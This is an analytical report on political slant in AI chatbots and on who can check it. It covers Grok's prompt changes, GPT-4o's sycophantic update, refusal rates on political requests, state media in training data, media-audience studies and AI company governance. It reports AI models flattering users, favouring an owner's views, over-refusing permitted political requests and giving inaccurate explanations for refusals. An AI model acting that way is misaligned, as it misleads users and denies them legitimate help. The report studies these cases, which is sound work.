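The next change was much easier to spot, because on May 14 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. This went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that, according to xAI, someone had gotten around the company's review process and changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific answer on a political topic. xAI never said who had made the change. It promised stricter checks and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, IT-Online reported.

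The public has only xAI's word that employees acted alone in February and May. Both changes fit Musk's interests or stated views, but that doesn't show he ordered them.

Musk's role in the July changes is clearer. In June, Grok said that right-wing violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence. He accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact.

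The New York Times tested how xAI's system prompts affected Grok's answers by putting 41 political questions to it through the API with prompts from different dates. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when it had the May prompt, but with the July 6 prompt it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. By July 11, answers to more than half the questions had moved right, especially on the economy and government. About a third had moved left, mostly on social issues, according to a passage from the Times in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version that xAI sold to businesses without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, so the prompts probably caused most of the slant.

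Musk also intervened over a single answer. When Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilization, he said he would "fix that by morning". The answer then changed to "low fertility rates", a longstanding concern of Musk's, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

Controlling Grok's answers precisely was harder. Late on July 7, an xAI update accidentally restored some old instructions, and Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the company's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot on X. The old instructions told Grok to be "maximally based", slang for saying what you think even if it offends people, and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Some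 critics put more blame on the new line about politically incorrect claims, which xAI removed and then brought back a week later.

According to Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025), Musk complained that attempts to make Grok less "woke" too easily turned it into MechaHitler. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that Grok had also often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues. An owner can evidently change a model's answers overnight without controlling exactly what the new answers will be.

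#### Looking up the owner's opinion

Grok 4, which xAI released on July 9, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on the first try by asking which side Grok supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Grok looked up Musk's views and answered "Israel". Another user got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead.

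Techdirt called Grok's searches for Musk's views deliberate deception. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, thought they were probably unintended. The system prompt and the search tool's instructions didn't mention Musk, and when Willison asked whom "one" should support rather than whom Grok supported, the model compared both sides at length. A hidden order to follow Musk would probably have affected the answers to both questions. Willison guessed that the model had information about who owned xAI and used it when asked for its own opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation on July 15 and told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of Musk's stated beliefs.

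If that explanation is right, an owner's views can get into a chatbot's answers without anyone at the company asking for it. This would be most likely with owners who post their opinions constantly.

### One guideline in "Explain this post"

X users can press a button to have Grok explain a post, and the company publishes the instructions it gives Grok for this task. In 2026, Tsirtsis and colleagues used those instructions to test whether the explanations favored one side on abortion.

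Tsirtsis and colleagues chose 39 posts that supported abortion rights (pro-choice) and 39 that opposed them (pro-life). Grok explained each post five times, with three claims per explanation, or 1,170 claims in total. Another AI model then labeled each claim pro-choice, pro-life or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, more than half supported the position and 4% opposed it. After allowing for repeated tests of the same posts, they estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (plausible range 9 to 38).

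The researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time to find the cause of the slant. Only the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" clearly increased it. Adding that guideline to the other three widened the gap by 20 points (plausible range 11 to 28). Without it, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have had the subject in mind. The slant could come from the views that appear mainstream in the model's training data. But X chose the wording, and can now see its effect and decide whether to keep it.

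The test was limited because it covered one topic, relied on an AI judge, and the researchers ran the published instructions through the API instead of pressing the button on X. Still, this case is more worrying than MechaHitler in one respect, because a reader of any single explanation would probably have noticed nothing odd. The pattern became visible only when somebody compared hundreds of them.

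### An accident at OpenAI

The Grok changes reached a fairly small audience. In April 2025, OpenAI made a mistake in a product that 500 million people used every week, a figure from its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to post-training, in which the company had combined several changes that each looked good alone. One change added a reward for answers to which users had given a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

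The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off, but none of the release tests measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. By Sunday, users' reactions had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about a day.

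The episode is useful evidence about detecting changes in a model's behavior, although nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted the flattery, and flattery isn't a slant toward a party. OpenAI had the weights, the training records and the usage data, and it still released a change that ordinary users noticed within days. A small shift in how the model described a tax proposal would have been much easier to miss, since users would have had no reason to complain.

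### Chinese rules and refusals abroad

China's government openly tells suppliers what their models may say. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard from February 2024 requires suppliers to keep two lists of test questions, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first list and no more than 5% of the second, so a supplier can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

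The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but a downloaded model can still reflect them when people use it elsewhere. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested two DeepSeek models and eight from American companies. Meta set up the Board to review its decisions about content, and one of the ten models was Meta's. In March 2026, the researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and the other five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

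On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The table shows some individual results.

| Model | Refusals, places that permit criticism | Refusals, places that punish it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

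American cloud companies hosted all the models, and the researchers had turned off the hosts' optional filters, so DeepSeek's refusals probably came from its training and not from a filter in China. In this table, Claude had a larger gap than DeepSeek, and Google's and Meta's models had gaps about the same size as DeepSeek's. Chinese law can't explain why American models refuse to mock the king of Thailand, though it may well explain how DeepSeek treats China.

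The Board couldn't determine the cause, but suggests bias in the training data, side effects of safety training, deliberate restrictions or some mixture of these. Local law doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Taiwan strongly protects speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four places that permit criticism. Anthropic may have trained the model to be careful with subjects that look dangerous or disputed, such as Taiwan's status. A model trained to protect dissidents from arrest might also refuse to write a flyer about Saudi Arabia, even for someone in Brisbane.

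The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, at times stating that it didn't write such material about any political leader, but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi would have wrongly believed that the model refused such requests for every leader.

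The pattern was different for opinions, which models declined to give about 41% of the time for both groups. When they answered, they were less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments, but also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against them. They often cited the risk to protesters. This looks more like caution than sympathy for those governments, although it can still help them by discouraging protest.

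### State media in the training data

A government can also influence models it doesn't regulate, by filling the internet with its own version of events and removing others. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that tested this, five of them about China.

Researchers first compared about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public collection of training text, with articles that Chinese authorities had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other websites had copied the text. A supplier that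 blocked official sites would therefore still collect most of the matching documents.

Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models had trained on the same text by giving them the first ten words of distinctive phrases from state-coordinated articles. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly.

The researchers then trained the open-weight model Llama 2 on additional Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 government-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

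Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about China, without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to give answers more favorable to the government in the local language if the country had a less free press.

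Together, these studies make a fairly strong case that state media caused the slant in commercial models, though no single study proves it. The Llama experiment shows that state media text can have this effect, and the other studies show that such text is present in training data and that the models' answers lean the expected way. However, text written freely in Chinese may also be more favorable to China than text in English, and Llama 2 may have been unusually easy to change because it had been trained on so little Chinese. *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, but that they expect governments to try.

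China is the best-studied case, but *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media in 114 languages from 136 countries in training text.

Suppliers can respond to propaganda in training data by filtering it out, which is also an intervention. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered Russian-language text on certain topics. They argue that Russian law suppresses other views on these topics, so unfiltered text would mostly repeat the state's position. They also cite the Latvian media regulator's restrictions on Russian state-controlled sites. Some people will disagree with the developers about what counts as propaganda, but they can read the developers' reasons, whereas X users had no explanation to read when Grok started bringing up South Africa.

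### Rare, or unseen?

The discovered changes came to light in quite different ways.

| Change | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Grok ignores sources critical of Musk and Trump | Users read the prompt | Until users reported it |
| Grok brings up South Africa | Users saw irrelevant answers | Several hours |
| Grok distrusts the media and is "politically incorrect" | xAI published the prompt, and reporters tested it | On and off from July 2025 |
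| Old instructions return and Grok praises Hitler | Users saw the posts | 16 hours |
| Grok looks up Musk's opinions | Users read the search steps on screen | Less than a week |
| "Explain this post" favors pro-life posts | Researchers tested published instructions | Unknown |
| ChatGPT flatters users | Users and OpenAI noticed the tone | About four days |

Some of these changes were so crude that users couldn't miss them. In most of the other cases, people could read the prompt or watch the model search. Grok may therefore appear in the table partly because xAI lets people see more. A supplier that kept its prompts secret and made smaller changes might not appear in it.

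The legal scholar Clay Calvert says fears that companies secretly train models to distort facts are speculative, unlike the refusals that the Oversight Board measured (Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*). That is fair for secret training, since there is no confirmed case of it here, but less so for deliberate slant in general, because xAI changed Grok's political answers on purpose and the Times measured the result.

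We can infer little about the number of hidden cases from the number discovered unless we know what share of cases outsiders find. If they have found one subtle change, there have probably been about two in total if they catch half of all such changes, but about 20 if they catch one in 20. Researchers could estimate this share by secretly planting small slants in test copies of a chatbot and counting how many the usual auditors find.

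A better answer would come from the kind of tamper-proof record that Banerjee and Aarne recommend. It would need to cover the weights, the instructions to reviewers, the system prompts, the filters and the rules for web search. For each change, it would need to show the date, who approved it and whether an owner or a government had asked for it. xAI's public prompts are a small part of such a record, and they made the Times test and the abortion audit possible. But they don't cover training, and outsiders can't confirm that they match the prompts in use.

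Auditors would also need the old versions, so they could ask a model the same political questions before and after each change. If they found hardly any unreported shifts at several suppliers through an election year, subtle interference would probably be rare. If there were many, auditors could use the log to tell whether the shifts followed a request from an owner or an official, or came from routine updates like OpenAI's. The log would be weakest on informal government pressure, because a minister's phone call would appear only if the person who took it wrote it down.

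## Whether users leave a slanted source and whether more suppliers protect them

Exposing a slant does little good unless users move to another chatbot or the supplier loses so much money that it backs down. Even if nobody leaves, rival suppliers may limit the damage, because a slant in one chatbot doesn't reach people who use a different one. Evidence on this is scarce for chatbots but fairly good for television and social media, where researchers have followed audiences and votes after a change in content.

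### Fox News arrives on cable

Rupert Murdoch launched Fox News in October 1996. Cable companies had room for few new channels and each made its own deal, so some towns got it years before their neighbors. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared votes in 9,256 towns, about a fifth of which had the channel by November 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in the others. Voting trends in the two groups had been similar before the channel existed.

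That came to about 200,000 votes nationwide, in an election decided by 537 votes in Florida. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News persuaded between 3% and 28% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide mainly because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. The low figures count anyone who remembered watching in the past week, while the high figures count only people who recorded at least half an hour of viewing in a diary.

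The effect was probably somewhat smaller than first estimated. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the towns thought to lack Fox News had it. With better data, the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points.

Martin and Yurukoglu also measured the effect after nearly every town had Fox News. They used the channel's number, which might be 25 in one town and 65 in another for reasons unrelated to local politics. People watch a channel more when its number is low. A typical difference in number added about 2.5 minutes of viewing a week, which raised the Republican vote by 0.3 points among the people who watched more because of it.

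They fitted a model to these data and estimated that Fox News added 0.46 points to the Republican vote in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008, as its audience grew and its coverage moved right. I put less weight on the later figures because they depend on the model's assumptions about how viewers' politics change over time.

In the same model, slant reduced Fox News's audience. With more centrist coverage in 2008, its viewing would have risen by about 35 minutes per person per week, from roughly 60. The smaller audience may not have reduced its profit, since cable companies may pay more for a channel that differs from the rest. But it did limit how much slant could help Republicans, because moving further right drove away liberals the channel might have persuaded. By 2008 Fox News was already slightly to the right of the position that would have won Republicans the most votes.

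### When the owner changes and the viewers stay

Viewers who disliked Fox News could choose not to start watching it. A chatbot user whose supplier changes the system prompt is more like a viewer whose local station gets a new owner, because the change comes after they have already started using the source.

In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a chain known for conservative commentary, bought 14 stations from a smaller company. Ten of them had their own news broadcasts. Compared with other stations in the same markets, those ten increased national politics' share of their news time by about 3 percentage points and cut local politics' share by about 1.5 points. Their language also moved to the right by about one standard deviation across local stations. Politics may not have been the only motive. A segment made once can run on every station in the chain, and Sinclair's stations also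 ran more about Trump's scandals.

Few viewers left after the sale. A typical newscast drew roughly 25,000 households, and the audience fell by about 600, a drop too small to distinguish from zero. The data covered only the first three months or so, so people may not have had time to react. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer had about 7,000 fewer households watching than their local competitors, which could mean that viewers leave slowly. However, *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and Ornaghi, 2026) found that Sinclair tends to buy stations whose news already has low ratings, so some of that gap probably existed before Sinclair bought them.

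Martin and colleagues studied station purchases by the three largest chains. Coverage of local events fell by around 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount after Nexstar did, and didn't clearly change after Gray did. Viewers hardly reacted. For Sinclair, the researchers could rule out an audience loss of more than about 3%. They point out that when viewers respond this little, owners have more freedom to interfere with the news, whether to save money or for political reasons.

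Rival stations still seem to have protected residents' political knowledge, as the purchases had no detectable effect on whether residents knew who represented them in Congress. Martin and colleagues think this is because most markets have several stations with news, and federal rules generally stop one owner from holding more than one of a market's top four stations. The effect on knowledge was larger when the purchased station had a larger share of the local news audience. DellaVigna and Kaplan similarly found that Fox News had less effect in towns with more cable channels.

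This protection depends on separate ownership. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated how far each cable news channel could have swung the 2008 vote if its owner had cared only about influencing the election. Their estimates were about 16 points for Fox News, 19 for CNN and 6 for MSNBC, but 29 for a single owner of all three.

### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested what happens when people change sources. In September 2020 they paid regular Fox News viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN, typically for six or seven hours a week, and quizzed them on the programs to make sure they had watched. About 800 people took part, more than 300 of them in the paid group, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

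That month, CNN concentrated on COVID-19 and the integrity of the election, while Fox News concentrated on race and protests. By the end, people in the paid group were 10 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden's supporters were happy when police officers got shot. They also rated Trump about 3 points lower on a "feeling thermometer", the researchers told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*. But the experiment had no visible effect on how they voted.

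The participants also became more doubtful that Fox News would report it if Trump did something bad. When the payments stopped, most went back to Fox News anyway. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that many of the effects then appear to have faded, though Kalla calls the later data inconclusive. This study comes closest to directly testing whether people leave a source after learning about its slant, and the result is discouraging. However, 92% of the participants were Republicans, who may have liked the slant or thought CNN's was worse.

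Many people who watch a partisan channel don't fully share its politics. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, linked viewing records to data about viewers' politics. Weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party made up more than half of the partisan channels' audiences. They argue that qualities unrelated to politics can attract such viewers, and that watching then becomes a habit. Most viewers of partisan television watched only one such channel and stayed with it.

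Chatbots could easily attract users in the same way. Someone who picks one because it writes good code will also get its answers about a ballot measure, and may be easier to persuade than someone who chose it for its politics. But according to PolitiFact, Broockman and David Rothschild of Microsoft Research found that people's online news habits are less partisan and less persistent than their television habits.

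### Social media feeds, switched on and off

Facebook, Instagram and X use an algorithm to choose and order the posts each user sees. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead. These users saw a substantially different mix of political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes.

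In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both directions without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which is the default.

Turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. Party loyalty didn't change. Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of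 these attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The algorithm showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organizations 58% less often. People who switched to the algorithm began following conservative activists. If they switch back, they still see posts from those accounts, so turning off the algorithm removes only part of its influence. This could also explain the Meta result, since those users had already used the algorithm for years.

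The slant didn't drive people away from X. Users who switched to the algorithm were 5.2 percentage points less likely to cut back on using the site, probably because it also showed them more popular and entertaining posts. The experiment also doesn't show that anyone at X wanted a conservative slant. Earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk bought the platform.

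The positive results come from a group of only about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves. They were older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. Reweighting the data to allow for such differences didn't change the results, but these users may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### Why the results differ

| What changed | Effect on the audience | Effect on views or votes |
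|---|---|---|
| Fox News joined a town's cable channels | Not comparable, since the channel was new | Republican vote up about 0.3 points in 2000 |
| Sinclair bought a local station | Little or no loss | No clear change in knowledge of representatives |
| Fox News viewers got paid to watch CNN | Most went back afterward | Beliefs and opinions changed, but votes did not |
| Meta turned the algorithm off for some users | Less time on the platforms | None detected |
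| X users turned the algorithm on | More use | Policy views moved right, but party loyalty did not change |
| X users turned the algorithm off | Perhaps slightly less use | None detected |

Some of the differences come from what the researchers measured. People change their minds about this month's news much more easily than they change parties, so a study that asks only about party loyalty will tend to find no effect. Other differences come from how much of a person's information changed. The CNN viewers heard about events that Fox News had barely covered, while Facebook users with a chronological feed still saw posts from the same friends and pages. Consistent with this, Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook entirely became less polarized.

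The Fox News studies also cover years of viewing by millions of people. Even if very few viewers change sides in any given month, the changes can add up to a measurable number of votes over that time. An experiment with a few hundred people over four weeks would miss an effect of 0.3 points.

The results from X suggest that removing a slanted instruction from a chatbot may not undo its effects. But the same mechanism may not apply to chatbots, because they have no list of followed accounts. A chatbot's memory of past conversations could preserve some of the slant. Otherwise, the effects may fade faster than those of a slanted feed.

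### How easily chatbot users can leave

Chatbot users have some advantages over television viewers. They can find a model that leans the other way, as Convovo's test of GPT and Grok showed, and switching costs little. New suppliers can also offer a decent alternative more easily as good models get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

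Many people already use more than one chatbot. In Pew's figures, 49% of American adults use chatbots, and the shares who use each of the six main ones add up to 113%, so the average user has about 2.3. Some of that use is surely occasional, and people with two chatbots don't necessarily ask both the same question. A voter who gets a confident, polite answer from one has little reason to check it with another.

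Defaults discourage switching. About three-quarters of the X users in the experiment had the default feed, and a lower channel number led people to watch more Fox News. A chatbot built into a phone or an office program has a similar advantage, which probably matters most for casual users. Heavier users have a reason to stay with a chatbot that remembers them, because they would have to explain their job, family and preferences again to a rival.

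People may also leave for a chatbot that agrees with them, which wouldn't make them better informed. Martin and Yurukoglu describe a feedback loop in which people watch a channel they agree with, move toward its views, and then like it even more. They estimate that cable news accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in polarization among the American public in the years they studied, though that growth was fairly small. A chatbot with memory could produce the same loop by adjusting to each user, without anyone switching chatbots.

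### Slants that suppliers share

Having more suppliers protects the public only if their slants differ. The models that edited posts for Tsirtsis and colleagues mostly leaned the same way, although they came from companies in the United States, France and China. The researchers suggest this may be because the companies trained them on much of the same internet text.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* suppliers have equal numbers of users. Their slants vary in size and direction, with a standard deviation of *σ*, and any two suppliers' slants have a correlation of *r*. The typical size of the average slant across all users is then

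average slant = *σ* × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *r*)

| Number of suppliers | Unrelated slants (*r* = 0) | Partly shared (*r* = 0.5) | Mostly shared (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| 10 | 32% | 74% | 95% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 71% | 95% |

The percentages are relative to the slant of a single supplier. Going from one supplier to ten removes about two-thirds of the average slant if the suppliers' slants are unrelated, but about a twentieth if they are mostly shared. The values of *r* are illustrative, and researchers would have to estimate the real value by giving many models the same questions.

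Competition should therefore help most against an owner who slants a chatbot for personal reasons, as Musk did with Grok's instructions in July 2025, because other owners are unlikely to want the same slant. It should help much less against slants that come from training data that suppliers share. It also helps little against a government that gives every supplier the same order, as China's does.

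### When one supplier's product uses another's model

Counting chatbots can overstate how many models people have to choose from. On October 7, 2026, Musk announced that Grok Bot, an app that carries out tasks for its users, would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other outside models as well as his own company's. *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Musk promised "the best back end model for any given task" but didn't say which models would handle which tasks.

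This kind of *routing*, in which software sends each request to one of several models, could either spread a model's slant to more users or limit its reach. A user who picks Grok Bot because they distrust Anthropic may get Claude's answer without knowing it, so a slant in Claude's weights would reach the users of both companies. But routing also makes Musk's company less dependent on its own model, so a slant in that model would reach fewer of its users' tasks.

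The company that routes requests still writes the instructions that go with each one, and it can now also influence the answer by choosing the model. It could send questions about taxes to whichever model gives the answer it prefers, without altering any model. An auditor who tested each model separately would not detect this. Musk gave quality as the reason for his choice, and nothing suggests that Grok Bot routes requests by politics. If a product showed which model wrote each answer, people could easily check whether it does.

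### Companies that switched to Chinese models

Open-weight models test whether users will leave a supplier, because anyone can download one and switch. American companies have done so. A November 20, 2026, report by the Republican chairs of two House committees found that startups and large companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Its examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

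So business customers do switch, even from famous American suppliers. But these companies switched for price and quality, so their example doesn't show that customers will leave over slant. They chose models from a country whose government openly restricts what chatbots may say. That isn't necessarily careless, because a slant on Taiwan hardly matters in a tool that fixes code, and a company that runs its own copy of a model can retrain it. The people who use a product often have no say in the choice. A traveler who asks Airbnb for help, for example, doesn't pick the model.

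The committee chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. If they are right, a model becomes much harder to leave once a company has built its products around it, even if the company downloaded it for free. The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. Excluding Chinese models would reduce the influence of China's government but leave some buyers with fewer suppliers. Building up American models would add suppliers, which seems better for competition, although a government that pays for models may also want a say in their answers.

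### What would show whether users leave

It would be hard to tell from total user numbers whether Grok's changes in July 2025 drove users away, even though the changes were public and users could easily switch to other chatbots. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, the day after Grok's posts praising Hitler appeared, so some people may have arrived for the new model while others left over the posts.

Records for individual accounts would be much more useful. Researchers would need weekly use for several months before and after a slant became known, with users of other chatbots as a comparison group. They would also need to know where users went, because a move from Grok to a more balanced chatbot is evidence for protection, while a move to one with the opposite slant is evidence for sorting. They should count political questions separately, because a person might keep using a chatbot for spreadsheets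 but stop asking it about elections.

Even these records wouldn't show which users had heard about the slant, but an experiment could. Researchers could choose a chatbot with a well-documented slant, tell a random half of its users about it, and give everyone an easy way to take their saved memory to a rival. If no more than about 3% of the informed users left over the next year, as with Sinclair's viewers, the threat of losing customers would be a weak restraint on owners. If a quarter left and stayed away, few suppliers that depend on revenue could ignore the loss. Researchers should count business customers separately, because one company that stops building on a slanted model can move millions of people off it at once.

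## Who can overrule the heads of AI companies

If few customers would leave over a slant, somebody inside the company may have to stop the person who ordered it. At an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Several large AI suppliers have changed this arrangement so that founders, or a body with a public mission, stay in control even when other people own most of the company.

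### How a minority owner can win every vote

A share normally carries one vote, but some companies give their founders shares with ten. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 13 with ten votes each, and the public holds 87 with one vote each. The founder then has 130 of the 217 votes, or 60%, and wins even if every other shareholder objects. If *x* is the founder's fraction of the shares, then

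founder's share of the votes = 10*x* / (1 + 9*x*)

This exceeds one half when *x* is above 1/11, so owning slightly more than 9% of the company is enough to win any simple majority vote.

In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the shares. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, but these proposals can't pass without his votes.

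Founders with ten-vote shares lose control if they sell or give away enough of them. Anthropic removed this risk when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven cofounders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Issuing more stock doesn't reduce that percentage.

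The seven founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company. Any four of them can decide how the special share votes, so four people who together own less than 6% of Anthropic can outvote everyone else. If most of the founders can't agree, the special share's votes divide in the same proportions as the public's. The special share expires once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

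### Who can dismiss the chief executive

| Supplier | Who controls shareholder votes | Who can remove the chief executive | Body with a public mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, when choosing directors | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit |
| Anthropic | The seven cofounders, on general matters | The board, where a trust elects four of seven directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |
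| Google (Alphabet) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with slightly over half the votes in 2025 | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | None with power over the company |
| SpaceX (Grok) | Elon Musk, with about 79% of the votes before SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 | The board, which Musk can replace | None |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | No majority holder, but a group of senior managers nominates most directors | The board | None |

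At Meta and SpaceX, the chief executive also holds the most shareholder votes. A director who objected to a slant that Zuckerberg or Musk wanted could complain or resign, but couldn't expect to overrule him. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answers to two founders who no longer run the company day to day. They could stop Pichai from slanting Gemini, but nobody at the company could easily overrule the founders if they wanted a slant themselves.

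Alibaba's managers keep their right to nominate directors however few shares they own, and shareholders can end that right only with 95% of the votes at a meeting. But the Chinese government can overrule both managers and shareholders. In 2020, days after Alibaba's founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators, the authorities halted a huge share offering by its affiliate Ant Group. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023. The government is therefore an effective check on owners, but it also decides what political content Alibaba's Qwen models may produce.

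#### OpenAI's Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI and Microsoft owns 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). The Foundation would keep this power even if it sold its whole stake, because a separate special share grants it (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*).

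The Foundation's independence is more doubtful. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critics' assessment, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. Sam Altman is one of the nine. If the Foundation decides by simple majority, replacing the company's board takes six votes, and at least four must come from people who sit on that board.

One of the two outsiders, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, leads a Foundation committee that can halt the release of a model it considers unsafe. But the committee's remit is safety and security, which might not cover a mild political slant.

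#### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees, who own no stock in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. On paper, the trustees could therefore replace directors until the board agreed to dismiss Dario Amodei, even against the founders' wishes.

The trust's power is limited in practice. One of its four board seats has an additional approval requirement, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Another was empty from May until at least early October, leaving six directors who could split evenly. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the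 founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class of voting stock, side with them.

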